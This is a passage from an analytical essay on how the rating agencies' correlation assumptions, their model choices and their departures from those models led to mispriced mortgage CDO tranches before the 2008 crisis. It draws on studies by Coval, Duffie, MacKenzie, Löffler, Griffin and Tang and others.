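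Choosing the asset correlation for the model is also hard. Risk managers often measured how companies' asset values moved together and used that number. Frye (2008), in *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model*, argues that this probably overstates how often companies default together. A lender may give more time to a company whose assets no longer cover its debts, and a company with plenty of assets may default because it has run out of cash. If such events are random, they make joint defaults rarer. Frye found that default data ruled out any uniform correlation above 0.108, which was lower than the values in use. But default data that cover few bad years tend to produce a low estimate.

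### What a second layer does to small errors

Coval and colleagues used a simplified version of this model to test how much ratings depend on its inputs. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. Each pool had a junior tranche that took losses up to 6 percent of the pool's value, a mezzanine tranche that took losses between 6 and 12 percent, and a senior tranche that took the rest.

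They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool at the same two points to make a CDO-squared. In the mortgage market, the original tranches correspond to MBS and the CDO-squared to an ABS CDO. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools. To rate each tranche, they compared its chance of a loss with the default record of corporate bonds rated by Fitch, the third large rating agency.

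The table shows the ratings at these settings and after a change in either the correlation or the default probability. BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating.

| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mezzanine | BBB− | BB− | B+ | B+ | CCC |
| Original senior | AAA | A+ | BBB− | AAA | A+ |
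| CDO-squared mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | BBB− | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

At the baseline, a CDO-squared built from mezzanine tranches rated BBB− had a mezzanine tranche rated AAA. Only about 2 percent of the original mezzanine tranches suffered any loss, and because the pools were independent, the losses almost never occurred together and rarely used up the 6 percent cushion beneath the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche.

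That cushion was fragile because each original mezzanine tranche was thin. Once a pool has lost 6 percent, each further percentage point of loss wipes out a sixth of its mezzanine tranche. When the default probability rose to 10 percent, the expected payoff on these tranches fell by 8 percent, more than the cushion could absorb, and the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche lost half its expected payoff. Even a rise to 7.5 percent, which would lower the bonds only from BB+ to BB−, lowered the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche from AAA to BBB−.

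At a default probability of 10 percent, the expected payoff of the original senior tranches fell by only 0.01 percent. They still lost their AAA rating because only small differences in risk separate the top grades. In Fitch's record, AAA bonds defaulted at a rate of 0.02 percent a year and BBB− bonds at 0.75 percent. The CDO-squared's senior tranche kept its AAA rating in all four tests, but fell to B− when the default probability reached 12.5 percent.

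Coval and colleagues call the 0.20 a default correlation, but their results do not fit the formula given above. They report that the junior tranche took a loss 97.5 percent of the time, so only one pool in 40 had no defaults. With a true default correlation of 0.20, defaults would cluster so much that about four pools in ten would have none. The published figures instead fit an asset correlation of 0.04 and a default correlation of about 0.01. On the same reading, the settings of 0.40 and 0.60 mean default correlations of only about 0.04 and 0.13, so small default correlations were enough to turn a AAA security into junk.

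The assumption that different pools are independent matters even more. It kept the CDO-squared's senior tranche at AAA, and it does not suit American mortgages, because national house prices affect every pool. Coval and colleagues did not simulate a factor common to all 40 pools, but Vasicek's formula for very large pools approximates its effect. With such a factor, the senior tranche would have about a 6 percent chance of a loss at the 0.40 setting and about 10 percent at 0.60. By comparison, Fitch's record implies that an AAA bond has about a 0.1 percent chance of default over five years.

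### One mistake with two names

The simulation treats default probability and correlation as separate inputs. But if defaults cluster because of a common factor, both depend on how likely that factor is to turn bad.

An invented example shows the link. Suppose that 5 percent of loans default over five years in normal times and 35 percent default if house prices fall nationally. Within each of these two scenarios, the loans default independently. Let P be the default probability in whichever scenario occurs. Two loans then both default with probability P², so J is the average of P² across the scenarios. Subtracting the square of the average of P leaves the variance of P, written Var(P), which measures how much P differs between scenarios. The formula for default correlation becomes:

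default correlation = Var(P) / (mean P × (1 − mean P))

If a national fall in house prices has a 5 percent chance, the mean default probability is 0.95 × 5 percent + 0.05 × 35 percent, or 6.5 percent. The variance of the default probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.35 − 0.05)², or 0.0043. Dividing that by 0.065 × 0.935 gives a default correlation of about 0.07.

| Chance of a national fall | Mean default probability | Default correlation |
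|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
| 1% | 5.3% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 6.5% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.15 |

An analyst who ignores the possibility of a fall in house prices will get the two numbers in the top row, and that omission makes both too low. A critic could describe this mistake as underestimating the chance of a fall or as underestimating correlation. The bank analysts who gave a steep fall only a 5 percent chance made a milder version of it.

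The risk of a senior tranche depends almost entirely on the chance of a national fall in house prices. If 5 percent of loans default in normal times and 35 percent default in a national fall, and lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, a large pool loses 2.5 percent in normal times and 17.5 percent in a fall. A senior tranche that starts to lose money when pool losses reach 12 percent is safe in normal times but takes a loss in every national fall. The same fall wipes out every mezzanine tranche that absorbs pool losses between 6 and 12 percent, so a CDO made of those tranches loses everything, no matter how many pools they come from.

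Misjudging how borrowers respond to a fall has a similar effect. If the analyst correctly gives the fall a 5 percent chance but expects only 20 percent of loans to default in it, the analyst will calculate a correlation of 0.02 instead of 0.07. Deborah Lucas suspected that Standard & Poor's had misjudged correlation. If S&P based its correlation estimate on the same forecasts as its stress tests, a low estimate of losses in a slump would have made the correlation estimate too low as well.

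Past defaults are a poor guide to default correlation if the record contains no national fall in house prices. Every period in such a record would show a default rate of about 5 percent, so the estimated correlation would be close to zero. If the chance of a national fall is 5 percent in each independent five-year period, a 30-year record will contain no fall about 74 percent of the time. Even if the chance is 25 percent, this will happen about 18 percent of the time. Thirty years without a fall are therefore reasonable evidence against a high risk of one, but very weak evidence against a 5 percent risk in each period.

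This weakens the argument that correlation was a hidden risk. Analysts could not have estimated the correlation from past defaults, but they could have calculated it by assuming some probability of a national fall in house prices and estimating how borrowers would respond. Several banks had estimated that response by 2005 and 2006, so the hard part was deciding how likely such a fall was.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz linked the two problems in 1992. In a passage that Donnelly and Embrechts quote, he asked whether securitisation was growing because lenders cared less about screening borrowers, and wrote that banks had shown ignorance of "the importance of correlation" and "the possibility of price declines". He was right about both, but he didn't estimate either in a way that a rating analyst could have used.

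The two mistakes can occur separately, because most rating models take the average default probability and the correlation as separate inputs. An analyst could enter the correct average of 6.5 percent and still treat the loans as independent. For a pool of 1,000 loans, the model would then show almost no chance of more than 100 defaults. In the example, there is a 5 percent chance of a national fall in house prices, in which about 350 loans default. Defaults can also cluster for reasons unrelated to house prices.

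### Shared risks that nobody measured

Some of the reasons that borrowers default together may be missing from the data. In *Common Failings*, published in February 2007, Das, Duffie and colleagues tested whether the factors that analysts could observe explained why American companies defaulted at similar times. Using data from 1979 to 2004, they found that defaults clustered more than those factors implied. Either one company's failure was harming others, or many companies shared a risk that nobody was measuring.

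Statisticians call an unmeasured risk of this kind "frailty". In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) added a frailty factor to a model of 2,793 American companies, 496 of which defaulted. The model already used each company's debts, asset volatility and recent share returns, along with interest rates and the stock market. The frailty factor drifted over time and raised or lowered every company's default risk by the same proportion. It couldn't be observed directly, but the model's estimate of it rose when more companies defaulted than the other factors predicted.

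They then calculated how many of the 1,813 companies in their data that were active at the start of 1998 might default over the next five years. They compared three versions of the model. Each company's individual risk was the same in all three, and only the amount of hidden risk that the companies shared differed. The 99th percentile is the number of defaults that the model gives a 1 percent chance of exceeding.

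| Hidden risk | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all companies throughout | 216 | 265 |
| Same unknown level in 1998, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Separate for each company | 144 | 150 |

In fact 195 companies defaulted. That outcome was practically impossible under the model without a shared hidden factor, but bad rather than astonishing under the model with one, at about the 91st percentile. The comparison is not a true forecast, because Duffie and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from data up to 2004, which included the heavy defaults of 2001 and 2002.

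The middle row shows that uncertainty can itself create correlation. In that version, the companies share the hidden factor's starting level, which the analyst does not know, but no new shocks from it after January 1998. If the level is higher than the analyst thinks, the estimates for all 1,813 companies are too low. Similarly, an analyst who is unsure whether 3 or 7 percent of a new kind of mortgage will default has the same uncertainty about every such loan, so pooling the loans does not reduce it.

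Adding the hidden factor barely improved the model's ability to identify which companies would default. A model can therefore rank individual borrowers as well as any other and still badly underestimate the chance that many will default together. A lender that checks its model only against individual outcomes would miss this error.

Duffie and colleagues suggest that false loan documents were a hidden factor of this kind in subprime lending. If brokers inflated incomes more than analysts assumed, thousands of loan files would overstate borrowers' incomes at once. Modellers could have allowed for this shared error without knowing how common the false documents were, but they did not examine it.

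It is less clear how much such a model would have changed the ratings. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) applied the frailty model to 279 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2004. On average, the model would have made the AAA tranches 12 percent smaller. It did identify weak deals. By December 2008, the agencies had downgraded about 80 percent of the AAA tranches of ABS CDOs that it marked as high risk, and none of those it marked as low risk. But cutting the AAA tranches of 2006 and 2007 by 12 percent would not have saved them from losses of two thirds or more. The model's hidden factor was estimated from corporate defaults, so it did not represent a collapse in national house prices.

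### Why one number cannot describe extreme losses

An analyst with the right average and the right correlation could still have gone wrong, because the shape of the copula also matters. Donnelly and Embrechts compared the Gaussian copula with the Gumbel copula. They drew 5,000 pairs of numbers from each, using the same bell curves and the same correlation of about 0.7. Both numbers were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. At three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5. The choice of copula mattered more for more extreme events, and there was less data on those events to guide it.

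Slides from RiskLab, a research group in Zurich, summarise a result that the statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved about the Gaussian case. If two variables have any correlation short of perfect and one is extreme, the chance that the other is also extreme approaches zero as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence, though the name is a little misleading, because extremes of positively correlated variables still coincide more often than they would by chance.

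House prices do not seem to behave this way. Zimmer (2012), in *The Role of Copulas in the Housing Crisis*, found that the Gaussian copula made house prices look less closely related than they were. Zimmer (2015), in *Asymmetric dependence in house prices*, found that extreme price movements in different parts of the United States tended to happen together, but found little sign of this between countries. Both articles appeared after the crash, so they are better evidence about the formula than about what anyone could have known in 2005.

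The invented example shows how much the shape of the distribution of defaults matters to a senior tranche. With a 5 percent chance of a national fall in house prices, the mean default probability is 6.5 percent and the default correlation is 0.07. A Gaussian copula with an asset correlation of about 0.21 matches both numbers. But the probability that more than 30 percent of a large pool of loans default is 5 percent in the example and only about 1 percent in the copula.

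A modeller could make up the difference by raising the asset correlation to about 0.48, although the model would then fit moderate losses badly. Someone who took a national fall in house prices seriously could therefore have used the Gaussian copula with inputs that gave the senior tranche a realistic risk. Ignoring such a fall would have led to errors with most other formulas too. Giving it too little weight was the larger mistake, and the copula's shape made that mistake worse.

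### Senior tranches as bets against economic disaster

A single borrower may default in a boom because of illness or divorce. In the invented example, again with a 5 percent chance of a national fall, only about 27 percent of loan defaults (1.75 of the 6.5 percentage points) happen during a fall, but all of the senior tranche's losses do. Pooling averages out the borrowers' individual misfortunes, and the junior tranches absorb ordinary losses, so the senior tranche is left with the risk of a disaster that affects everyone.

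Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a simple tranche that pays $1 if the share of bonds defaulting in a pool stays below a limit L, and nothing otherwise. In any given state of the economy, each bond defaults with probability p, which is higher in bad times. With n bonds in the pool, the chance that the tranche fails in that state is approximately:

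1 − N(√n × (L − p) / √(p(1 − p)))

In a small pool, a few unlucky defaults can make the tranche fail even when the economy is healthy. As the pool size n grows, the chance of failure falls towards zero in states where p is below L and rises towards one where p is above L. A tranche on a very large pool therefore fails only in the worst states of the economy.

People value money most in bad times, when other investments are losing value and jobs are scarce. If two bonds have the same chance of default, the one that defaults only in a severe slump should therefore pay more interest. Investors might accept less interest on a bond that defaults only if a hurricane strikes, because hurricanes seldom coincide with widespread losses on their other investments. Credit ratings measure how likely a bond is to default, or how much its holders should expect to lose. They don't measure whether those losses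 will come in bad times, so two bonds with accurate AAA ratings can carry very different risks.

Coval and colleagues tested whether investors received the extra interest. They compared tranches of the CDX, an index of credit default swaps on American companies, with stock market options, whose prices show what people will pay for protection against a crash. An investor who took a similar risk in options could have earned four to five times as much interest above the safe rate as an AAA tranche paid. The gap remained even when they assumed the stock market could not fall more than 60 percent over five years. From 2004 to 2007, senior tranches paid about the same as ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating, which suggests buyers thought the two were equally risky.

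That evidence comes from corporate debt rather than mortgages, and it assumes that option prices were a fair guide to the cost of crash risk. Economists also disagree about it. Luo and colleagues cite research by Francis Longstaff and Arvind Rajan which found that models could explain CDO prices well. But the argument about timing does not depend on whether the prices were right. A bank that owns 1,000 unrelated bonds, each with a 0.1 percent chance of failing, should expect to lose about one. If it instead owns 1,000 senior tranches with the same chance of failing, all exposed to the same house prices, it will usually lose none, but about one time in a thousand it will lose nearly all of them.

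## What the rating agencies assumed about correlation, and what they could have known

To rate an ABS CDO, an agency had to assume a figure for the correlation among the mortgage securities in the CDO's pool. Whether the danger was hidden depends largely on where the agencies got those figures and whether they could have found better ones.

### The numbers in the models

The fullest account is *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on documents and 87 interviews, mostly with people from the industry. All three large agencies had adopted Gaussian copula software for CDOs by 2004, and the software required an asset correlation for each pair of securities.

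| Agency | Asset correlation between two subprime securities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard & Poor's | 0.3 | Probably copied from its figure for companies in the same industry |
| Moody's | 0.22, plus 0.1 if issued at about the same time | Past rating changes, adjusted by judgement |
| Fitch | About 0.55 | Expert judgement |

Fitch's figure of 0.55 may have been no stricter in practice than S&P's 0.3, although it looks the strictest. Fitch's software simulated one year at a time and reset every surviving security at the start of each year, which made mass defaults rarer. Fitch also rated only about 15 percent of CDOs by 2006–07, while Moody's and S&P each rated at least 85 percent.

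The agencies had little evidence for estimating the correlation between mortgage securities. A modeller could estimate the correlation between companies from share prices, past defaults, or the prices of tranches on a credit index. Mortgage securities had no share prices and had rarely defaulted, and nobody traded tranches of a subprime index until February 2007.

One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that S&P tried to estimate the correlation from data but could not get a stable answer. It therefore kept the 0.3 it already used for companies in the same industry, although another source suggests the estimate succeeded. S&P had chosen 0.3 for companies in 2001 partly because it produced ratings similar to those from its previous method.

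The correlation the agencies assumed nevertheless looked cautious. An analyst named Parisi reported in 2004 that losses on pairs of American mortgage pools had an average correlation of 0.06 between 1995 and 2002. But house prices did not fall nationally in those years, so the data could not show how a national fall would affect the correlation.

The 0.3 correlation also mattered less when S&P chose it, and it hardly affected ratings in 2001. Subprime securities then made up only 30 to 40 percent of a typical ABS CDO, and S&P used a correlation of 0.1 between securities of different kinds. If 35 percent of a pool is subprime, both securities are subprime in about 12 percent of pairs. By 2004 the subprime share was often 75 percent or more. That raises the figure to at least 56 percent, so the 0.3 correlation largely determined the ratings.

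The agencies had a financial reason not to raise their correlation assumption. One interviewee said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB tranches unprofitable to create, and the agencies earned fees from those deals. MacKenzie doubts that fees explain the original choice, since nobody in 2001 seems to have foreseen its effect. That is a good defence of the original choice, but it does little to justify keeping the same number after the pools had changed.

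### Two departments and one shared risk

At each agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When ABS CDOs appeared, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given, as it did with colleagues' ratings of company bonds, and analysed only the CDO layer.

Mortgage analysts worked with loan characteristics and stress scenarios but had no explicit measure of correlation, while CDO analysts used a model that included correlation but not house prices or individual loans. Neither group was responsible for working out what a national fall in house prices would do to the junior tranches of many pools at once.

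As a result, the agencies often counted the benefit of diversification twice. Moody's mortgage analysts assumed that losses were less uncertain if a pool's loans were spread across the country, according to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The CDO analysts then assumed a further reduction in risk from combining securities from several such pools. Combining company bonds removes a lot of risk because many of the problems a company can have are specific to it. But a pool of thousands of mortgages from many states already has little risk specific to any one loan or state. The remaining risk is mainly national, so adding more pools does little to reduce it.

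In Vasicek's model, a junior tranche of a very large pool fails whenever the pool's common factor falls below a certain level. The asset correlation between two such tranches is therefore the correlation between their pools' common factors. Using 0.3 for this correlation means assuming that the pools share only 30 percent of the variation in those factors, even if both contain subprime loans from all over the United States.

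Applied to individual loans, the same assumption means that if two loans in one pool have an asset correlation of 0.15, two loans in different pools would have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045. The correlation between a borrower in Phoenix and one in Miami would be more than three times as high if their loans were in the same pool as if they were in different pools. Loans in a pool often came from the same lender in the same year, which explains some difference, but probably not one so large.

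The agencies already had a better method for a similar product. When a CDO-squared was built from CDOs of company debt, a single group rated both layers. It merged all the underlying debts and ran its model on the combined pool, a method the industry called a "drilldown". This counted diversification only once and revealed when several CDOs held debts of the same company. Drilldowns made these deals less profitable, and MacKenzie notes that the market for the deals never came close to the size of the ABS CDO market.

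Doing the same for mortgages would have required loan records from many deals and a model of how each deal distributed its cash. MacKenzie's interviewees still considered this impractical, mainly because of the computing involved. But an agency could have discovered that a correlation of 0.3 was too low without a full drilldown.

### A calculation that nobody wrote up

Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies tried a shortcut out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages and set the correlation between loans at between 0.3 and 0.4, the level that best matched the usual ratings of mortgage tranches. They then simulated losses, allocated them among different deals, and recorded when each deal's BBB tranche defaulted. The correlation between the BBB tranches was about 0.8.

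The specialists were not responsible for rating ABS CDOs and thought their method was simplistic. They never wrote it up.

The risk of an AAA tranche depends heavily on whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.8. In 2006, S&P's software assumed that a BBB mortgage security had a 0.488 percent chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. The table shows the results of Vasicek's formula for a very large pool of BBB securities, using S&P's default probability and three correlations.

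| Asset correlation | Share defaulting in a one-in-1,000 disaster | Chance that at least 56% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 1 in 660 |

If defaulted securities pay nothing, an AAA tranche needs a cushion of 14 percent to survive a one-in-1,000 disaster at a correlation of 0.3, and 66 percent at 0.8. The typical cushion was about 24 percent. An agency that assumed a correlation of 0.8 could have given an AAA rating to only about a third of such a CDO.

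The last column shows that the assumed default probability was far too low, as was the assumed correlation. If each security has a 0.488 percent chance of default, the chance of a mass default cannot be much higher than 1 in 200, even if all the securities always default together. A realistic correlation would have made the error in default probability less dangerous, because the larger cushion would have absorbed most of the losses.

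The evidence for the 2006 calculation is one participant's recollection, which is weaker than a dated document. However, Goldman Sachs began modelling ABS CDOs in a broadly similar way at about the same time, and its results also seem to have been much more pessimistic than the standard method's. The reasoning about pools with a shared common factor also points to a correlation well above 0.3, and it could have been done with data available in 2006.

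### What researchers had published

Cowan and Cowan (2004) made the first estimates of mortgage correlation from the defaults of individual loans, according to *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults* (Ventura and Varotto, 2023). Cowan and Cowan studied a large portfolio from one subprime lender and found that defaults were more correlated among loans with weaker internal credit ratings. This finding was a reason to treat subprime loans differently from others, but it came from a single lender and concerned loans rather than tranches.

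That distinction matters because the correlation between individual mortgages seems to be fairly low. International bank rules set it at 0.15. Ventura and Varotto examined 25 million mortgages made between 1999 and 2017, including those that went bad in the crisis, and found that 0.15 was a cautious upper limit, although correlation varied widely with borrowers' credit scores and locations. Their data came from Freddie Mac and covered only fixed-rate loans, so they are a poor guide to the worst subprime lending. Still, an analyst who correctly assumed that loans were only slightly correlated could have been badly wrong about the junior tranches built from them.

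Mark Adelson, a securitisation analyst, published the closest warning that MacKenzie found, in 2003. Adelson argued that the usual methods for both asset-backed securities and CDOs understated correlation and ignored how it could rise in a downturn. But his examples of higher correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.4, so a reader at S&P could have concluded that 0.3 was already high enough. The sharpest criticism of S&P's software was that it assumed zero correlation between companies in different industries, but this assumption was irrelevant to a pool of subprime securities.

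The agencies also assumed low correlations for company loans. *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) studied collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from loans to companies. The agencies assumed a default correlation of only 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 afterwards. Nickerson and Griffin estimated 0.12 when they allowed for both observable risks and "frailty", the unmeasured risk that companies share. They calculated that the agencies' figures understated the CLOs' credit risk by 26 percent.

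These are default correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with the asset correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities, and they do not show what the right figure for mortgages was. But according to Ventura and Varotto, when Nickerson and Griffin estimated the model from pre-crisis data alone, it still gave higher correlations than the agencies had assumed. So the low assumptions for company loans were at least partly an error that someone could have found in time.

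### What a standard forecast of house prices would have shown

For mortgages, the most important shared risk was a national fall in house prices. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, tested whether an ordinary statistical forecast made in mid-2005 would have given such a fall a realistic chance. The simplest model used was:

y(t) = a + ρ × y(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the percentage change in house prices in quarter t, a is a constant, ρ measures how strongly one quarter's change carries over into the next, and ε(t) is a random shock. Löffler estimated the model from past prices and simulated 100,000 house-price paths up to the third quarter of 2008.

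The result depended heavily on the data. The Case-Shiller national index began in 1987, and most of its history was a boom. Even the worst one in 1,000 outcomes based on that index showed roughly flat prices, followed by small declines after three years, so a risk manager who relied on it alone would have seen no cause for concern.

But the estimated ρ was 0.918, so high that a standard test could not rule out price growth that accelerated forever. Löffler argues that a careful risk manager would have distrusted such a model and looked for a longer record. The federal housing agency OFHEO published an index that went back to 1975. After adjusting it for inflation, Löffler obtained a ρ of 0.527 and much more pessimistic forecasts. In the worst 1 percent of forecast outcomes, prices in the third quarter of 2008 were at least 2 percent below their actual level.

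Löffler then checked whether this depended on the choice of model. In a more complicated model that fitted the data better, the 1 percent worst case was 14 percent below the actual level. Without the adjustment for inflation, the simple model's worst case almost exactly matched the actual level. Löffler also estimated a 0.25 percent chance that prices would closely follow their actual path, rising into 2006 and then falling, which is about as rare as the events banks said they prepared for.

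Fannie Mae's stress test was much milder. It assumed an immediate 5 percent fall in house prices followed by a return to normal growth. Within three years, prices in that scenario were higher than in the worst 3 percent of Löffler's simulations.

The main weakness of the exercise is hindsight, because Löffler wrote in December 2008 and knew which index would produce the alarming forecast. House prices also kept falling after the period he tested. The OFHEO index covered few homes with subprime loans, so matching it was easier than predicting the prices that mattered most to ABS CDOs. The forecast also does not show that a crash was likely.

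A 1 percent chance of such a fall within about three years is roughly ten times the chance of default that an AAA bond was supposed to have over five years. So even an agency that thought a crash very unlikely had to make sure that AAA tranches would survive one. In 2003, Moody's introduced a model for safer mortgages that ran each pool through 1,250 economic scenarios, but house prices in those scenarios rose by an average of about 4 percent a year. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, Moody's did not begin using a similar model for subprime pools until late 2006.

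At least one agency knew how much its models depended on house prices. Löffler cites a 2007 report in which analysts at Fitch admitted that their models "would break down completely" if prices fell for an extended period.

### When analysts departed from the model

The correlation inputs do not explain all of the AAA ratings. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses records from one of the three large agencies, unnamed in the paper, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The records contained the agency's model inputs and the largest share of each CDO that could be rated AAA under the model.

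On average, the model allowed 63.4 percent of a CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5 percent, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. The gap was smaller for the 373 ABS CDOs, where the model allowed 71.7 percent and the agency rated 79.8 percent AAA. But the gap for ABS CDOs grew from almost nothing for those issued in 2003 and 2004 to 10.1 percentage points in 2006 and 15.3 in 2007.

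Griffin and Tang tested whether legitimate reasons for departing from the model, such as an insurer's guarantee on the top tranche or an unusually experienced manager, explained the rating committees' adjustments. These reasons accounted for almost none of the variation. The best predictor was the model's own result, since the deals with the lowest AAA shares in the model received the largest additions. For the lowest fifth of deals, the model allowed an AAA share of 42.6 percent and the agency added another 26.8 points. The agency later downgraded deals with larger additions more than the others, which suggests that the committees had not been adding useful information.

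The agency had also published the highest default probability it would accept for an AAA rating. Only about 1 percent of the CDOs issued before April 2007 met that standard, and more than 90 percent met only the standard for AA. Newer deals then began to comply, but the agency kept applying the looser standard to older ones. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of the change. They estimated that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its published standards.

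Even so, following the model strictly would not have saved investors in ABS CDOs. Suppose that AAA tranches made up 79.8 percent of a CDO and lost 67 percent of their value, which is at the low end of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's estimates. If the AAA share had been 71.7 percent, the same cash would have gone to fewer AAA holders, who would have lost about 63 percent. The additions were a serious failure of conduct, but the model's own errors caused most of the losses.

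Griffin and Tang did not test whether the agency's correlation inputs were right. The agency's records show an average correlation of 0.53 among the holdings of ABS CDOs, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.3 that MacKenzie reports for the two largest agencies. The unnamed agency may have been stricter than the others, or the figures may measure different things. Many of these CDOs held securities rated well above BBB, so a large AAA share at a correlation of 0.53 does not contradict the banker's arithmetic, which was for CDOs built from BBB tranches.

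### What the securities lost

MacKenzie compares the default probabilities in S&P's CDO software with what happened to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

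The AAA mortgage securities mostly kept paying as promised. The failure rate Moody's reported for its 2006 Aaa securities, just under 10 percent, is higher, but it covers a different set of securities and counts failures differently. Moody's had downgraded about 80 percent of those Aaa securities by mid-2009, so downgrades were much more common than missed payments in the top layer of mortgage securities. The downgrades alone could hurt an investor who had borrowed against these securities.

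The losses were concentrated in the layers that bankers used to build ABS CDOs. By the end of 2008, Moody's had downgraded more than 90 percent of the Aaa tranches of ABS CDOs from 2006, and most of these later missed payments. Larry Cordell and colleagues counted 727 CDOs worth $641 billion and projected that they would eventually lose $420 billion, about two thirds of the total (cited in Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012, *Lemons and CDOs*).

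The downgrades were also unusually steep. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff cite research by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz showing that Moody's average downgrade of a structured security was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 notches in 2008. During the wave of company bankruptcies between 2000 and 2002, the average rating change for corporate bonds was 1.8 notches downwards.

The rating agencies probably understated correlation for both ABS CDOs and CLOs, but by July 2009 they had downgraded 79 percent of the AAA-rated ABS CDOs in Griffin and Tang's sample and only 30 percent of the CLOs. A low correlation assumption leaves a security vulnerable to a shared shock, and the collapse in house prices hit subprime borrowers much more directly than it hit the companies whose loans backed CLOs.

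The securities in ABS CDOs were also worse than their ratings suggested. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer compared the contents of 528 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 with similar securities outside CDOs. Those inside were downgraded at least twice as severely as others with the same initial rating. After adjusting for yield and other visible features, they still did at least 50 percent worse. CDO managers had an incentive to buy the highest-yielding securities with a given rating, and those tended to be the weakest. The agencies' models relied on ratings, so they did not account for this selection.

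### Which parts of the error were hidden

The clearest examples of rating agencies dismissing evidence involved their own results. One agency's committees regularly gave AAA ratings to a larger share of a CDO than its model supported. Moody's also gave its top rating, Aaa, to 88 percent by value of the CDO tranches it rated after its first mass downgrades in July 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff.

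The risk from correlation between junior tranches went mostly unexamined. The specialists who arrived at 0.8 used a published model and the agencies' own ratings. They never reported their result to anyone responsible for ABS CDOs, so no one dismissed it. The agencies' organisation explains why neither of two groups was responsible for the question, but each agency's managers chose that organisation and could have asked one group to examine both layers.

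The part the agencies could not have known was smaller than the part they could, and it shrank between 2001 and 2006. No one could have learned the correlation from records of past defaults or calculated the exact chance of a national fall in house prices. Outsiders also could not tell how many loan files were false, and they could see only part of the weakness of the securities that CDO managers selected. When S&P chose a correlation of 0.3 in 2001, mortgage securities had rarely defaulted and the pools were still fairly varied, so an honest analyst could have made the same choice. By 2006 the pools consisted largely of subprime securities, and an analyst could have seen that a crash would hit all of them together, even without predicting one.

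## How banks and funds came to hold the same positions

By 2006 an analyst could have seen that a crash would hit many mortgage securities at once, but not how many firms had bought them with borrowed money. Nor would the analyst have known what would happen when all those firms tried to sell, which matters because owners can get into trouble together even if their assets never default.

Firms end up with the same assets partly because they fit similar models to the same data. Capital rules add to this by making the same AAA bonds attractive to every bank. Many firms also borrow from the same short-term lenders, who may all want their money back in the same week.

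### How forced sales spread losses

Suppose a fund uses $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money to buy $100 of bonds. It is leveraged ten to one, the most its lenders allow. If the bonds fall 2 percent, the fund has $98 of bonds and $8 of its own money, which supports only $80 of bonds at that ratio. The lenders make a margin call, a demand for cash or collateral, and the fund sells $18 of bonds, almost a fifth of its holdings, to repay part of its debt.

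If few others own these bonds, buyers can absorb the sale and the price barely moves. But suppose many funds own them with the same leverage, and the price falls 1 percent for every $10 of bonds each fund sells. The table shows what happens to one fund, assuming for simplicity that it finishes each sale before the price falls again.

| Round | Fall in price | Fund's own money afterwards | Bonds it must then sell |
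|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $8.00 | $18.00 |
| 2 | 1.8% | $6.56 | $12.96 |
| 3 | 1.3% | $5.71 | $7.65 |
| 4 | 0.8% | $5.27 | $3.93 |

Each fall is smaller than the last, and the price settles about 6.4 percent below where it started. The fund has about $4.90 left. The original fall cost it $2, and the forced sales cost it about $3 more.

Lenders can make this worse by becoming more cautious as prices fall. If they cut the permitted leverage from ten to eight after the first fall, the fund must sell $34 of bonds in the first round instead of $18.

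### The correlation crisis of 2005

Something like this happened in May 2005, three months before Rajan spoke at Jackson Hole, with CDOs of company debt rather than mortgages. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reconstructs it from interviews with people in the market.

Banks had been using credit default swaps to pass the risk of middle CDO tranches to investors, who in effect insured the banks against losses. The banks ended up with more of this insurance than they wanted, since they would have to record a loss if its price fell, so they sold similar insurance to hedge funds. The hedge funds covered the cost by insuring others against losses on equity tranches, which brought in more in premiums than they paid the banks. They chose the amounts so that a general change in companies' credit would affect both positions about equally.

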